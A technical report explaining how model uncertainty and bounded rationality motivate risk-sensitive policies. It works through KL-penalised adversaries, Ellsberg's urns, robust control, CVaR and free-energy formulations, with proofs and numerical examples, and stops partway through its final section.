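# Bounded rationality and model uncertainty as reasons for risk-sensitive policies

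## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A risk-sensitive policy chooses actions based on the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average. A risk-averse policy gives up some average payoff to avoid bad outcomes, and a risk-seeking policy does so for a chance at very good ones. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, neither is rational once payoffs are measured in utility. Economists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have still built risk-sensitive agents. One reason they give is that an agent should hedge when it does not fully trust its model of its environment, or when it cannot work out its best action even with a correct model.

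In *Modeling Friends and Foes*, Ortega and Legg (2018) write that an agent that does not know its environment well can choose to attribute adversarial or friendly qualities to it. An adversarial environment, in their sense, reacts to how the agent acts in a way that lowers the agent's payoff, and a friendly one reacts in a way that raises it. Neither kind needs to have intentions. Ice on a road has none, but a driver who plans as though it will lie exactly where the tyres go will drive differently from one who trusts the forecast. Ortega and Legg describe such cases as a limit on knowledge, which the agent typically responds to with a risk-sensitive policy.

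The error may come from the agent's model or from bounded rationality, meaning that the agent lacks the time, memory or computing power to find its best action. Ortega and Legg illustrate model error with an agent that trains in a simulator and prepares countermeasures by assuming that the real environment differs from the simulated one in an adversarial way. They treat the two sources of error alike, although they are different problems. If a robot's controller is optimal for a simulated floor but fails on the real one because the simulated friction was wrong, more computing would not have helped. A better model would not help a chess player, who knows the rules perfectly but cannot follow them out to the end of the game.

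They also assert the link without arguing for it, so a reader who wants the argument has to assemble it from other work. The assertion takes up a few lines of their introduction, and the rest of the paper solves a game against an environment whose attitude is already fixed. The game includes no rule for how hostile an environment an agent should assume for a given amount of ignorance. The only example of an imputed attitude in those introductory lines is adversarial, so the friendly case has no stated motive.

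### Expected utility

Suppose an agent chooses an action $x$, after which the environment produces an outcome $y$. The agent has a reference model $Q(y|x)$, its best available estimate of how likely each outcome is, and a utility $U(x,y)$ for how much it wants each one. Expected utility theory tells it to pick the action with the largest average:

$$EU(x)=\sum_y Q(y|x)\,U(x,y)$$

Suppose one action gives a utility of 50 for certain, and another gives 0 or 100 with equal chances. Both average 50, so expected utility theory ranks them equal. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) states this generally: the theory treats two actions as the same if their average utilities are equal, even if the variances are very different. This applies to utility, not money. A person who prefers 50 dollars for certain to an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing may still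 be maximising expected utility, because the second 50 dollars can add less utility than the first. Risk-sensitivity here means caring about the spread of utility that remains after accounting for any such difference.

The formula is also linear in the agent's own choice probabilities, so randomising never beats the best single action. If one action is worth 3 and another 5, tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth 4. If two actions tie, mixing them is worth the same as taking either one, so there is always a deterministic best choice.

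The theory also assumes that the model $Q$ is correct, so a probability of 0.5 leads to the same decision whether it comes from ten thousand observations or a guess. And "pick the largest" assumes that every candidate has been evaluated without using time or computation. Ortega and colleagues point out that this second assumption quickly fails. Efficient algorithms can find the best policy for a known Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, but no efficient algorithm finds the exact optimum when the process is unknown or the agent sees only part of its state.

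### Kinds of doubt, and two measures

A box of 100 balls is enough to separate three situations that everyday speech runs together.

- **Risk** is uncertainty about an outcome whose probabilities the agent knows. The box holds 50 black and 50 white balls, the agent knows it, and black has a chance of 0.5.
- **Model uncertainty**, which economists call ambiguity, is uncertainty about which probabilities are the right ones. The agent knows only that every ball is black or white. There are 101 possible compositions, and one of them is true.
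- **Misspecification** is the case in which none of the models the agent considers is true. The agent still has its 101 compositions in mind, but the box really holds 35 black, 35 white and 30 red balls. Whichever composition the agent settles on, its chances for black and white add up to 1 when they should add up to 0.7, so it must overvalue a bet on at least one of the two colours.

The certainty equivalent of an uncertain prospect is the sure payoff that the agent values equally. If payoffs are measured in utility, an even chance of 0 or 100 has a certainty equivalent of 50 for an agent that maximises expected utility. A more cautious agent might value the same gamble only as much as a sure 40, which means it would give up 10 in expected utility to avoid the risk.

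KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a distribution $P$ has moved from a reference $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is in bits if the logarithm is to base 2 and in nats if it is natural. Suppose $Q$ is the even box. A $P$ that puts white at 0.75 and black at 0.25 is 0.19 bits away, a $P$ that is certain of white is 1 bit away, and $P=Q$ gives zero. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ in the 0.75 case gives 0.21 bits, so the divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. If $P$ gives any probability to something that $Q$ rules out, the divergence is infinite. The box with red balls is therefore infinitely far from every model that allows only black and white. An agent that starts from such a reference model and guards against all models within some fixed divergence of it gets no protection from red balls.

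### The two-box choice

The classic case against treating model uncertainty as risk comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Ellsberg used urns with red and black balls; Ortega and colleagues use boxes and add a rule change partway through. The left box holds 50 black and 50 white balls. The right box also holds 100 balls, black and white in unknown proportion. A person picks a box and wins 100 dollars if a ball drawn from it is black. Most people pick the left box. Before the draw, the rules change so that white wins instead, with the contents of both boxes unchanged. Most people stay with the left box.

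No prior, meaning a set of weights on the 101 possible compositions, can explain both of these people's choices. Any prior averages out to a single chance $p$ of drawing black from the right box. Preferring the left box when black pays requires $p<0.5$, while preferring it when white pays requires $1-p<0.5$, so $p>0.5$, which contradicts the first condition. For example, a prior that is pessimistic about black, under which the right box holds 40 black balls on average, explains the first choice. But it puts the chance of white at 0.6, so a person with that prior would prefer the right box when white pays.

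Ellsberg's evidence is informal. He put a hypothetical question to colleagues and other willing respondents, though many of them were experts. Some chose consistently with the theory. A minority preferred the unknown urn both times, which no prior fits either. L. J. Savage, whose axioms are the foundation of subjective expected utility, was among those who stuck with choices that violated the axioms after thinking them over. Ellsberg attributed the difference to ambiguity, which depends on how much information people have about the probabilities and how far they can rely on it. Most respondents had no preference between the two colours in the unknown urn, which suggests that they had no particular composition in mind and did not trust the even odds.

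Ellsberg raises the possibility that bettors suspect the experimenter of rigging the unknown box, but this suspicion would only change their prior. Someone who thought the box was short of black balls should be glad to learn that white now pays. An opponent who stocked the box after hearing which colour wins would explain why most people prefer the known box for either colour. The majority behave as if they faced such an opponent, even though the set-up rules this out by keeping the contents fixed. Ortega and colleagues model the choice this way. They start from equal weights on all 101 compositions and let the composition shift against the bettor, which produces an agent that leans towards the known box whichever colour wins. They interpret the discount on the unknown box as distrust of the model, and add that someone who knew and trusted the experimenter might value that box more highly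 instead. Whether such distrust is reasonable or a mistake is still disputed.

### Bounded rationality

The boxes concern knowledge, while the other half of the claim concerns computation and goes back to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed replacing "economic man", who knows nearly everything relevant and can calculate the best response to it, with an agent whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that organisms have. Simon counted the agent's own limits among the givens of its problem, just like how fast it can run, and remarked that part of what we call the environment may lie inside the organism's skin. This view extends easily to treating an agent's own errors as part of the environment's behavior.

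In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) says an agent can fall short of omniscience by not knowing all its alternatives, being uncertain about outside events, or being unable to calculate consequences. Only the last is a limit on computation. In chess, Simon estimated in the 1955 paper, sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations, but a player looking for a good move rather than the best one may need to examine fewer than 100. Simon called this satisficing, which means setting a level that is good enough and searching until an option reaches it. For example, a house seller who has settled on 15,000 dollars accepts the first offer above that figure without working out the odds of a better one.

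None of this is risk-sensitive yet, and in one of Simon's own examples a limit on computation made the decision-maker less sensitive to risk. Simon and three colleagues wanted a rule for smoothing a factory's production under uncertain demand, but the full problem was too hard to compute. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the problem easy to solve, and the resulting rule used only the expected value of future sales, not their spread.

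If limited computation gives an agent a reason to hedge, it is because simplifying leaves the agent with a false model. Simon observed in 1955 that an agent's simplifications create discrepancies between its model and reality. In other words, the model is misspecified, and an agent that knows it has simplified has some reason to distrust the answer. Simon also reports giving students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They avoided that option and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event. The claim would predict this behaviour, but an ordinary dislike of ruin could also explain it, and Simon himself called the exercise crude empiricism.

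The 1955 paper also ties the choice of decision rule to what the agent knows. If the agent knows the probabilities, it can maximise the average payoff. If it knows only which outcomes are possible, it can assume the worst and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Ortega and colleagues add the option of assuming the best, so an uncertain event can be reduced to a certainty equivalent by taking the minimum, the average or the maximum. For example, suppose a gamble has equally likely utilities of 0, 40 and 110. An agent that expects an adversary to pick the outcome values the gamble at 0, one that expects chance to pick values it at 50, and one that expects a friend to pick values it at 110. Only the agent that expects an adversary would take a sure 45 instead. The maximum also describes the agent's own future moves, because planning depends on whether a move raises or lowers the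 agent's payoff, not on who makes it.

### The parameters α and β

Minimum, average and maximum are points on a continuous scale. Ortega and colleagues give a single formula for the certainty equivalent that runs through all three, written here with $\beta$ for the case in which the environment makes the move:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_y Q(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}$$

The number β, the environment's inverse temperature, sets how far and in which direction the agent assumes its environment to depart from the reference model. A negative β stands for an adversarial environment, zero for an indifferent one that simply follows the model, and a positive β for a friendly one. For an even chance of utility 0 or 1, the formula gives these values:

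| β | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.38 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

The size of β can be interpreted only relative to the utility scale. If utilities ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, a β of −0.01 would express the same caution as −1 does here.

The agent has its own inverse temperature, α, which sets how far it can move from its prior policy, the probabilities with which it would act before deliberating. At α = 0 it cannot move at all, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the perfect optimiser described in textbooks. Ortega and Legg put both α and β into the objective of their friend-and-foe game. Other papers use different letters, or the same letters with different meanings, but in this report α and β always have the meanings given here.

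With a negative β, an agent can prefer the known box whichever colour pays, which no prior can produce on its own. Suppose a win has utility 1, the 101 compositions have equal weight, and each composition is valued by its chance of a win. Aggregating those values with β = −2 gives the unknown box a value of 0.42 whether black or white pays, against 0.50 for the known box in both cases. The preference arises only if β is applied to the composition and not to the draw. An agent that applied the same β to the draw as well would value both boxes at 0.28 and have no preference between them. Distrust of a model is therefore separate from dislike of a gamble, even when one formula expresses both.

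## How doubt about a model becomes aversion to risk

The formula that runs from the minimum through the average to the maximum is also the value of a game. Suppose an agent has settled on an action, so only the outcome $y$ is uncertain, and its reference model gives each outcome the probability $Q(y)$. Because the agent does not fully trust these probabilities, it imagines an adversary who can replace $Q$ with any other distribution $P$ to make the agent's expected utility as low as possible. Without a penalty, the adversary would put all the probability on the worst outcome, so the game imposes one proportional to the KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$. The penalty is small if the agent could hardly tell $P$ from $Q$ by looking at data, and large if $P$ flatly contradicts $Q$.

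The price is $-1/\beta$, which is positive because β is negative for an adversary. At β = −0.1, moving one nat costs the adversary 10 units of utility. At β = −1 it costs only 1, so a more negative β means a more dangerous adversary and a less trusted model. The adversary picks $P$ to minimise

$$\sum_y P(y)\,U(y)-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The central identity is that the smallest value the adversary can reach equals the certainty equivalent from before:

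$$\min_P\left[\sum_y P(y)\,U(y)-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\right]=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_y Q(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}$$

### Proof of the identity

Start from the tilted distribution, which reweights each outcome by the exponential of β times its utility:

$$P^*(y)=\frac{Q(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y Q(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}$$

Dividing by $Q(y)$, taking logarithms and solving for the utility gives

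$$U(y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P^*(y)}{Q(y)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$$

Now put this expression for $U$ into the adversary's objective. The terms in $\log Q$ cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*)$$

The adversary cannot change the first term. The second is a positive coefficient times a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the adversary's best choice is $P=P^*$, and the agent's value is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$. The same derivation covers the friendly case, where β is positive. The second term is then negative or zero, so an imagined friend who wants the largest value also picks $P^*$, which now gives more weight to good outcomes.

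The economists Hansen and Sargent reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*. They use a borrowed description of the tilt as a statistical version of Murphy's law. Their multiplier ξ is $-1/\beta$ here.

As β goes to minus infinity, the adversary's penalty vanishes and the value falls to the worst outcome to which $Q$ gives any chance. As β approaches zero, the penalty becomes prohibitive and the value is the ordinary average. As β goes to plus infinity, the value is the best possible outcome. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe the extremes as observers who believe only in the worst or only in the best. Van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, proved that between these extremes the value rises strictly with β unless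 the payoff is certain, in which case it stays constant.

For β close to zero, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_y Q(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}\approx \mathbb{E}[U]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[U]$$

The game makes the agent averse to risk, although nothing in it explicitly penalizes spread. The adversary can hurt the agent only by shifting probability from good outcomes to bad ones, which works only if the outcomes differ. To a first approximation, the adversary lowers the average by $|\beta|$ times the variance and incurs a penalty of half that amount. The remaining half is the agent's discount for risk.

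Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, print a minus sign in front of the variance term, but it should be a plus sign. With a minus sign, variance would increase the value of a risky prospect when β is negative, which contradicts their explanation that a pessimistic agent subtracts variability. Van den Broek and colleagues have the right sign, but they write the formula for costs, so their risk parameter θ is −β.

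### A gamble that pays 10 or 0

Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble that pays a utility of 10 or 0 with equal chances and a sure 4.5. Expected utility theory favours the gamble, which is worth 5 on average. At β = −0.1, the adversary lowers the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.27, which reduces the average to 2.69. This shifts the distribution by 0.11 nats and incurs a penalty of 1.11. Adding the penalty to the average gives the gamble a value of 3.80, so the agent takes the sure 4.5. At β = +0.1, the friend raises the chance of winning to 0.73, and the gamble is worth 6.20.

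| β | Chance of winning after the tilt | Average payoff at that chance | Charge for the move | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00005 | 0.00 | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.1 | 0.27 | 2.69 | +1.11 | 3.80 |
| −0.04 | 0.40 | 4.01 | +0.49 | 4.50 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| +0.1 | 0.73 | 7.31 | −1.11 | 6.20 |

The choice between the gamble and the sure payoff flips near β = −0.04. It flips only once, because the value of the gamble rises steadily with β while the sure payoff stays at 4.5. The variance is 25, so at β = −0.1 the variance approximation gives 5 − 1.25 = 3.75, close to the exact 3.80. At β = −1 it gives −7.5, which is impossible because the gamble cannot pay less than 0.

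The adversary's charge is added to the agent's valuation to give a bad scenario less weight the further it lies from the reference model. The agent does not actually receive it. An agent that believed the chance of winning was 0.27 would value the gamble at 2.69 and the opposite bet, which pays 10 when the gamble pays 0, at 7.31. An agent that hedges values both bets at 3.80, because the adversary, like the imagined opponent who stocks the unknown box, shifts the probabilities against whichever bet the agent has taken. A book chapter with the same title as Hansen and Sargent's article, *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, makes this point about worst-case probabilities in general. They depend on the utility function and the available choices, so they are a device for finding a robust decision and not the agent's considered opinion.

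### Tilting over outcomes and tilting over models

So far the adversary has interfered with the outcome itself. If the reason for caution is ignorance, this seems to be the wrong thing to interfere with, because it makes the agent as cautious about known odds as about unknown ones.

The alternative, as in the two-box choice, is to let the adversary interfere only with the agent's beliefs about which model is right. Let θ stand for a model, $\mu(\theta)$ for the weight the agent gives it, and $\mathbb{E}_\theta[U]$ for the expected utility if that model is true. The value is then

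$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[U]}$$

The agent takes an ordinary average within each model and applies the exponential only to the differences between models. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) builds its planning agent on this formula. The agent has a Bayesian belief about how its environment works. Because that belief may rest on a bad prior or a wrong assumption about how the data arise, the agent lets it shift by a limited amount towards the worst case or the best case.

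Three coins show the difference. In each case heads pays 10, tails pays 0, and β is −0.1. The agent knows the first coin is fair. The second has either a 0.7 or a 0.3 chance of landing heads, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The third is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed.

| Coin | Expected utility | Tilting over outcomes | Tilting over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 5.00 | 3.80 | 5.00 |
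| Chance of heads 0.7 or 0.3 | 5.00 | 3.80 | 4.80 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 5.00 | 3.80 | 3.80 |

For a single toss, the overall chance of heads is 0.5 with all three coins, so expected utility theory ranks them equal, and so does tilting over outcomes. Tilting over models gives them different values. The fair coin has only one model, so the adversary can't shift weight to a worse one, and the value stays at 5. With the third coin, the outcome depends entirely on which model is true, so the agent applies the full discount.

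The discount also disappears as the agent learns. One toss of the third coin reveals which kind it is, and after that tilting over models has no effect. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the same generally happens with unlimited data, as long as the true model is among those the agent considers. Tilting over outcomes, by contrast, takes 1.20 off the value of the fair coin on every toss, however many tosses the agent has already seen.

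On Hansen and Sargent's reading, tilting over outcomes can also be a response to ignorance. Their decision-maker has a single model and fears that it is misspecified in ways nobody can list. There are too many nearby alternatives to put a proper prior on them, so the decision-maker cannot tilt over models and instead guards against all the nearby distributions at once. On this reading the fair coin deserves a discount as well, because the belief that it is fair might be wrong. If it actually lands heads three times in ten, an agent that tilts only over models and considers only the fair one has no protection.

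This is a reasonable use of the formula, but β then has to reflect how well the probabilities are known, because nothing else in the formula does. Unless somebody sets a different β for each, a coin that a laboratory has tossed a million times gets the same discount as one found in the street. Tilting over outcomes can account for ignorance only through the choice of β, while tilting over models adjusts the discount without β being reset for each case.

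The outcome version also calls for caution because, as Hansen and Sargent point out, it ranks actions exactly as expected utility theory would with a different utility function, $-e^{\beta U}$ for negative β. In the example, the sure 4.5 has a transformed utility of −0.64 and the gamble averages −0.68, so the agent prefers the sure option. An observer couldn't tell from the agent's choices whether it doubts its model or has no doubts and a more sharply curved utility function. Tilting over models can be detected from behaviour, because the agent treats known and unknown odds differently, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did.

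The two can also be combined. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* penalizes the adversary at one rate for shifting the weights on models and at another for distorting the probabilities within each model. If the rates are equal, the two penalties add up to a single penalty on the KL divergence over models and outcomes jointly. The agent then values all three coins at 3.80 again, so it treats ignorance differently from chance only if the two rates differ.

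The chapter also works through a case where the outcome of tilting over models is less obvious. A decision-maker sees some data and must say which of two models produced it. A correct answer is worth 1 if the first model is true and 0.5 if the second is true, and the starting weights are 0.51 and 0.49. An adversary who can change those weights without penalty moves them to 0.22 and 0.78, towards the model for which a correct answer is worth less. The decision-maker responds by choosing a rule with the same expected payoff under either model, so that changing the weights no longer lowers the expected payoff. If the adversary is penalized for changing the weights, the worst-case weights lie between the starting weights and 0.22 and 0.78.

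### From exponential costs to robust control

The exponential criterion is older than its interpretation as doubt about the model. In Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), it reflects the decision-maker's preferences about risk. The decision-maker has a constant sensitivity to risk, trusts the probabilities, faces no adversary, and wants the policy with the highest certainty equivalent. The paper gives one procedure for finite-horizon problems and another for infinite-horizon problems.

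The idea of an adversary came from control engineering. In 1973 David Jacobson took the standard problem of steering a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, and replaced the expected cost with the expected exponential of the cost. The solution matched that of a deterministic game in which an opponent chooses the disturbances. A risk-averse controller would therefore apply the same control as one facing an opponent. This equivalence is a special case of the identity above.

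Jacobson's controller could see the state of the system. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, extended that work to hidden states and showed that much of the standard theory still holds. The best control is still a linear function of the state, and when the state is hidden, the controller can estimate it with a version of the Kalman filter, the usual method for tracking a system through noisy measurements. Modified forms of certainty equivalence also hold. In control theory, certainty equivalence means acting on an estimate as if it were the truth. It is different from the certainty equivalent of a gamble.

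Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, consider an engineer who has a nominal distribution for the noise but knows only that the true distribution lies within a certain KL divergence of it. They seek the controller that performs best in the worst case over these distributions. Risk-sensitive control is a tool for solving this problem, so it can be justified even if the decision-maker does not dislike risk.

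Hansen and Sargent brought these ideas into economics, where the model might describe a household's future income or a central bank's view of inflation. Their decision-maker has an approximating model but fears that the data come from a perturbed version of it. Hansen and Sargent (2014), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, relate several games of this kind to each other, to maximising the lowest expected utility over a set of priors, and to the risk-sensitive criterion they had used since 1995. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* traces the same development from Jacobson and Whittle to the economic models. In these models an agent can look more averse to risk than its ordinary utility function would explain.

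Van den Broek and colleagues extended the exponential criterion to a class of systems with nonlinear dynamics and interpreted β as the agent's attitude. An optimist expects the noise to carry it to its goal, and a pessimist expects to be carried away from it. At the extremes, both stop steering, because the complete optimist expects the noise to bring about the best outcome without its help and the complete pessimist expects the worst outcome whatever it does. So more pessimism does not always mean more precaution, since an agent takes precautions only if it believes they will work.

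Both lines of work are still active. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (2026) describes the exponential-cost problems of Howard, Matheson and Whittle as complementary to reinforcement learning that is robust to all models within some KL divergence of a nominal model.

### A price, a budget, or an average of the worst cases

Instead of penalizing the adversary for each nat of KL divergence from $Q$, we can set a hard limit. The adversary may then use any distribution within a fixed KL divergence of $Q$ without penalty, and none beyond it. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, treat this limit as an extreme penalty that is zero inside the permitted set and infinite outside it. They recommend a gradual penalty when no one has explicitly specified which models belong in the set.

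*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* shows that, for any one action, a limit on how far alternative models can deviate from the agent's own can be equivalent to a penalty on that deviation. The equivalent penalty rate is a Lagrange multiplier determined by the problem, and it changes from one action to the next. An agent with a fixed limit and an agent with a fixed penalty rate can therefore rank actions differently.

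A third way is to use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average payoff in a given worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The average over the worst 5% equals the lowest average payoff an adversary could produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 20, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. The adversary would multiply the probabilities of the worst 5% by 20, which leaves no probability for the other outcomes. With a 50% fraction, the gamble that pays 10 or 0 is worth 0, because the worst half of the outcomes all pay 0.

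Zhang and colleagues use a general theorem about convex risk measures, which include CVaR. A risk measure is convex if improving every payoff never raises the risk, adding a sure amount lowers the risk by exactly that amount, and the risk of a mix of two positions is never more than the corresponding weighted average of their risks. Every such measure is equivalent to a worst case over distributions, with some penalty on each distribution. A KL penalty produces the exponential formula, and a cap on how far each probability can rise produces CVaR. The connection between doubt and risk aversion therefore also holds for penalties other than KL divergence, although the form of the aversion depends on the penalty.

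It is easy to underestimate how much the aversion to risk depends on the penalty. Every rule in the next table except expected utility gives the 10-or-0 gamble a value of 3.80. The second gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise pays nothing.

| Rule | Gamble that pays 10 or 0 | One-in-a-million loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5.00 | −0.001 |
| CVaR over the worst 80.6% | 3.80 | −0.0012 |
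| KL budget of 0.029 nats | 3.80 | −4.0 |
| KL price with β = −0.1 | 3.80 | −862 |

An agent using CVaR gives the rare loss little weight, because its adversary can make the loss only 1.24 times as likely. Under the budget, the adversary can raise the chance from one in a million to about 4 in 1,000. Under the penalty of 10 units per nat, the adversary makes the loss practically certain. This takes 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, so the penalty is 138 units, much less than the 1,000 units of damage. The penalty for making an outcome certain depends only on the outcome's original probability, so the adversary will do this for any possible outcome if the loss is large enough.

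The sensible choice among these depends on how the model is likely to be wrong. If the agent's probabilities may be off by about a quarter in either direction, the cap behind CVaR describes its doubt well. If "one in a million" is a guess and the true figure could be one in a thousand, CVaR gives almost no protection, and the KL budget looks better. The value of −862 is hard to defend in either case, because it means that an agent only mildly cautious about coin tosses would give up 862 units to avoid an expected loss of a thousandth of a unit.

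### When the expectation is infinite

If losses have no upper limit, the same sensitivity can make the method unusable. For example, if a disturbance $w$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the utility is $-w^2/2$, the ordinary expected utility is −0.5. The exponential formula gives −0.69 at β = −0.5, −1.28 at β = −0.9 and −2.33 at β = −0.99. For β ≤ −1, it gives minus infinity.

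We can see why from the adversary's side of the game. The tilted distribution is still normal but wider, with a variance of 10 at β = −0.9 and 100 at β = −0.99. The damage from widening is proportional to the variance, and for large variances the KL divergence grows at nearly the same rate. As long as the penalty is more than 1 unit of utility per nat, it eventually catches up with the damage and the adversary stops widening the distribution. It never catches up when it is 1 or less. $Z$ is then infinite, so there is no tilted distribution, and the proof of the identity does not apply because it assumed that $Z$ is finite.

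In the control problem that Jacobson and Whittle studied, every policy has an infinite cost once risk aversion passes a critical level, so the controller has no basis for choosing among them. *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, calls this "neurotic breakdown".

The slides also include a numerical example of how caution affects cost before that point. The controller steers a chain of linked variables, and its cost depends on its effort and on the final value of the last variable. With β at zero, the average cost is 0.320 and its standard deviation is 0.387. At β = −1.25, the average is 5% higher and the standard deviation is 8% lower, which might be a good trade. At β = −2, the average is about a fifth higher than at β = 0, but the standard deviation is only 10% lower.

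The level of caution at which the breakdown happens depends on the problem. In a simple steering problem that van den Broek and colleagues solve exactly, this level is lower when the noise is stronger, when control is penalized more heavily, or when more time remains. A value of β that works for a short task can therefore fail on a longer version of the same task.

Infinite values cannot arise if utility has a lower bound, as it does in every coin example above. They also do not arise for the normal disturbance if the adversary has a KL budget instead of a penalty. With a budget of 0.029 nats, the adversary can raise the variance only to 1.38, and the value is −0.69. But if large losses are much more common than under a normal distribution, for instance if their probability falls off as a power of their size, the exponential expectation is infinite for every negative β, however close to zero.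 Under any KL budget, the adversary can then also make the expected loss arbitrarily large by moving a small amount of probability far enough into the tail. CVaR remains finite in such cases as long as the ordinary average does.

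## How limited computation enters the agent's objective

So far the agent has doubted its model but has always found the best response to it. Suppose instead that its model is perfect but its computation is limited. The obvious way to describe such an agent is to subtract a penalty for computation from its utility. The agent then picks the action $x$ with the largest $U(x)-C(x)$, where $U(x)$ is the action's utility and $C(x)$ is the penalty for evaluating it.

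Ortega and colleagues object that this makes the agent's problem harder. The difference $U-C$ is just another utility function, and maximising it also takes computation. The agent should then subtract a term for that computation, which creates a third problem, and so on without end. A chess player with five minutes left who spends four planning how to use them has only one minute to find a move. Reasoning about its own reasoning may still help an agent, but Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for its own deliberation in this way.

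In their alternative, the agent tries to maximise $U$ until it is interrupted at an unpredictable time, then acts on the solution it has reached. They model this as a game of incomplete information, in which the agent works through a series of increasingly demanding problems without knowing which will be its last. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have deliberately traded utility against computation, but it never calculates that trade-off and so avoids the regress. This works well when the deadline comes from outside, but an agent that chooses when to stop still has to judge whether more thinking is worthwhile.

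### Why the cost is a logarithm

Ortega and colleagues quantify the computation a decision requires by modeling deliberation as a random search. The agent draws options from a large, unordered collection until it finds an acceptable one. If a fraction $p$ of the options is acceptable, this takes $1/p$ draws on average, or a thousand draws if one option in a thousand is acceptable.

They then require three things of the cost. It depends continuously on $p$ and on nothing else, it is higher for rarer targets, and it adds up when the agent narrows its search in stages. Suppose a tenth of all flats are affordable and a tenth of those are also quiet. Finding a quiet, affordable flat must then cost as much as finding an affordable one plus finding a quiet one among the affordable ones. In symbols, $f(pq)=f(p)+f(q)$, and only a logarithm satisfies this:

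$$f(p)=-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log p$$

The positive number α is the agent's inverse temperature, and $1/\alpha$ is the price in utility of one nat of search.

The result depends mostly on additivity, which is also the easiest condition to doubt. The number of draws is not additive, because finding the flat in one stage takes 100 draws, while finding it in two stages takes 10 each, or 20 in total. With a logarithmic penalty, extending a search from 10 draws to 100 adds as much to the penalty as extending it from 100 to 1,000.

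Ortega and Braun reach the same logarithm through thermodynamics. In their example, a piston compresses a gas of one molecule to a fraction $p$ of its original volume at constant temperature $T$. This takes work equal to $-kT\ln p$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume fixes one bit of information about the molecule's position and takes about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. Turning a train to face north also fixes one bit but takes far more energy, so Ortega and Braun give each device its own conversion factor between information and work. The physical argument therefore supports the logarithm but does not determine α for a brain or a computer.

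### The free energy

Let $Q(x)$ be the prior policy, the probability that the agent draws option $x$, and let $a(x)$ be the probability that it accepts $x$ once drawn. A single draw then succeeds with probability $p=\sum_x Q(x)a(x)$, and the agent ends up choosing $x$ with probability $P(x)=Q(x)a(x)/p$. Taking logarithms gives, for every option,

$$-\log p=-\log a(x)+\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Now let the acceptance probability rise exponentially with utility, $a(x)=e^{\alpha(U(x)-U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility available. Averaging over the agent's final choices and rearranging gives

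$$\sum_x P(x)U(x)-\frac{1}{\alpha}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=U^*+\frac{1}{\alpha}\log p$$

The left side is the free energy, which is expected utility minus a coefficient times the KL divergence from the prior policy. The right side is the best available utility minus a penalty for the search.

The step most open to challenge is the exponential link between utility and acceptance. Ortega and colleagues define utility through search effort, following economists who infer preferences from choices, so the link holds by definition. If the utilities come from somewhere else, such as money or points in a game, the link is an extra assumption that the search argument does not support.

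*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) describes a derivation that needs no search. Suppose we know only an agent's prior policy and the average utility the agent achieves. The principle of minimum relative entropy selects the policy closest to the prior in KL divergence among all policies with that average utility. This leads to the same free energy, with α as the multiplier that enforces the known average.

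The policy that maximises the free energy is the prior tilted towards high utility:

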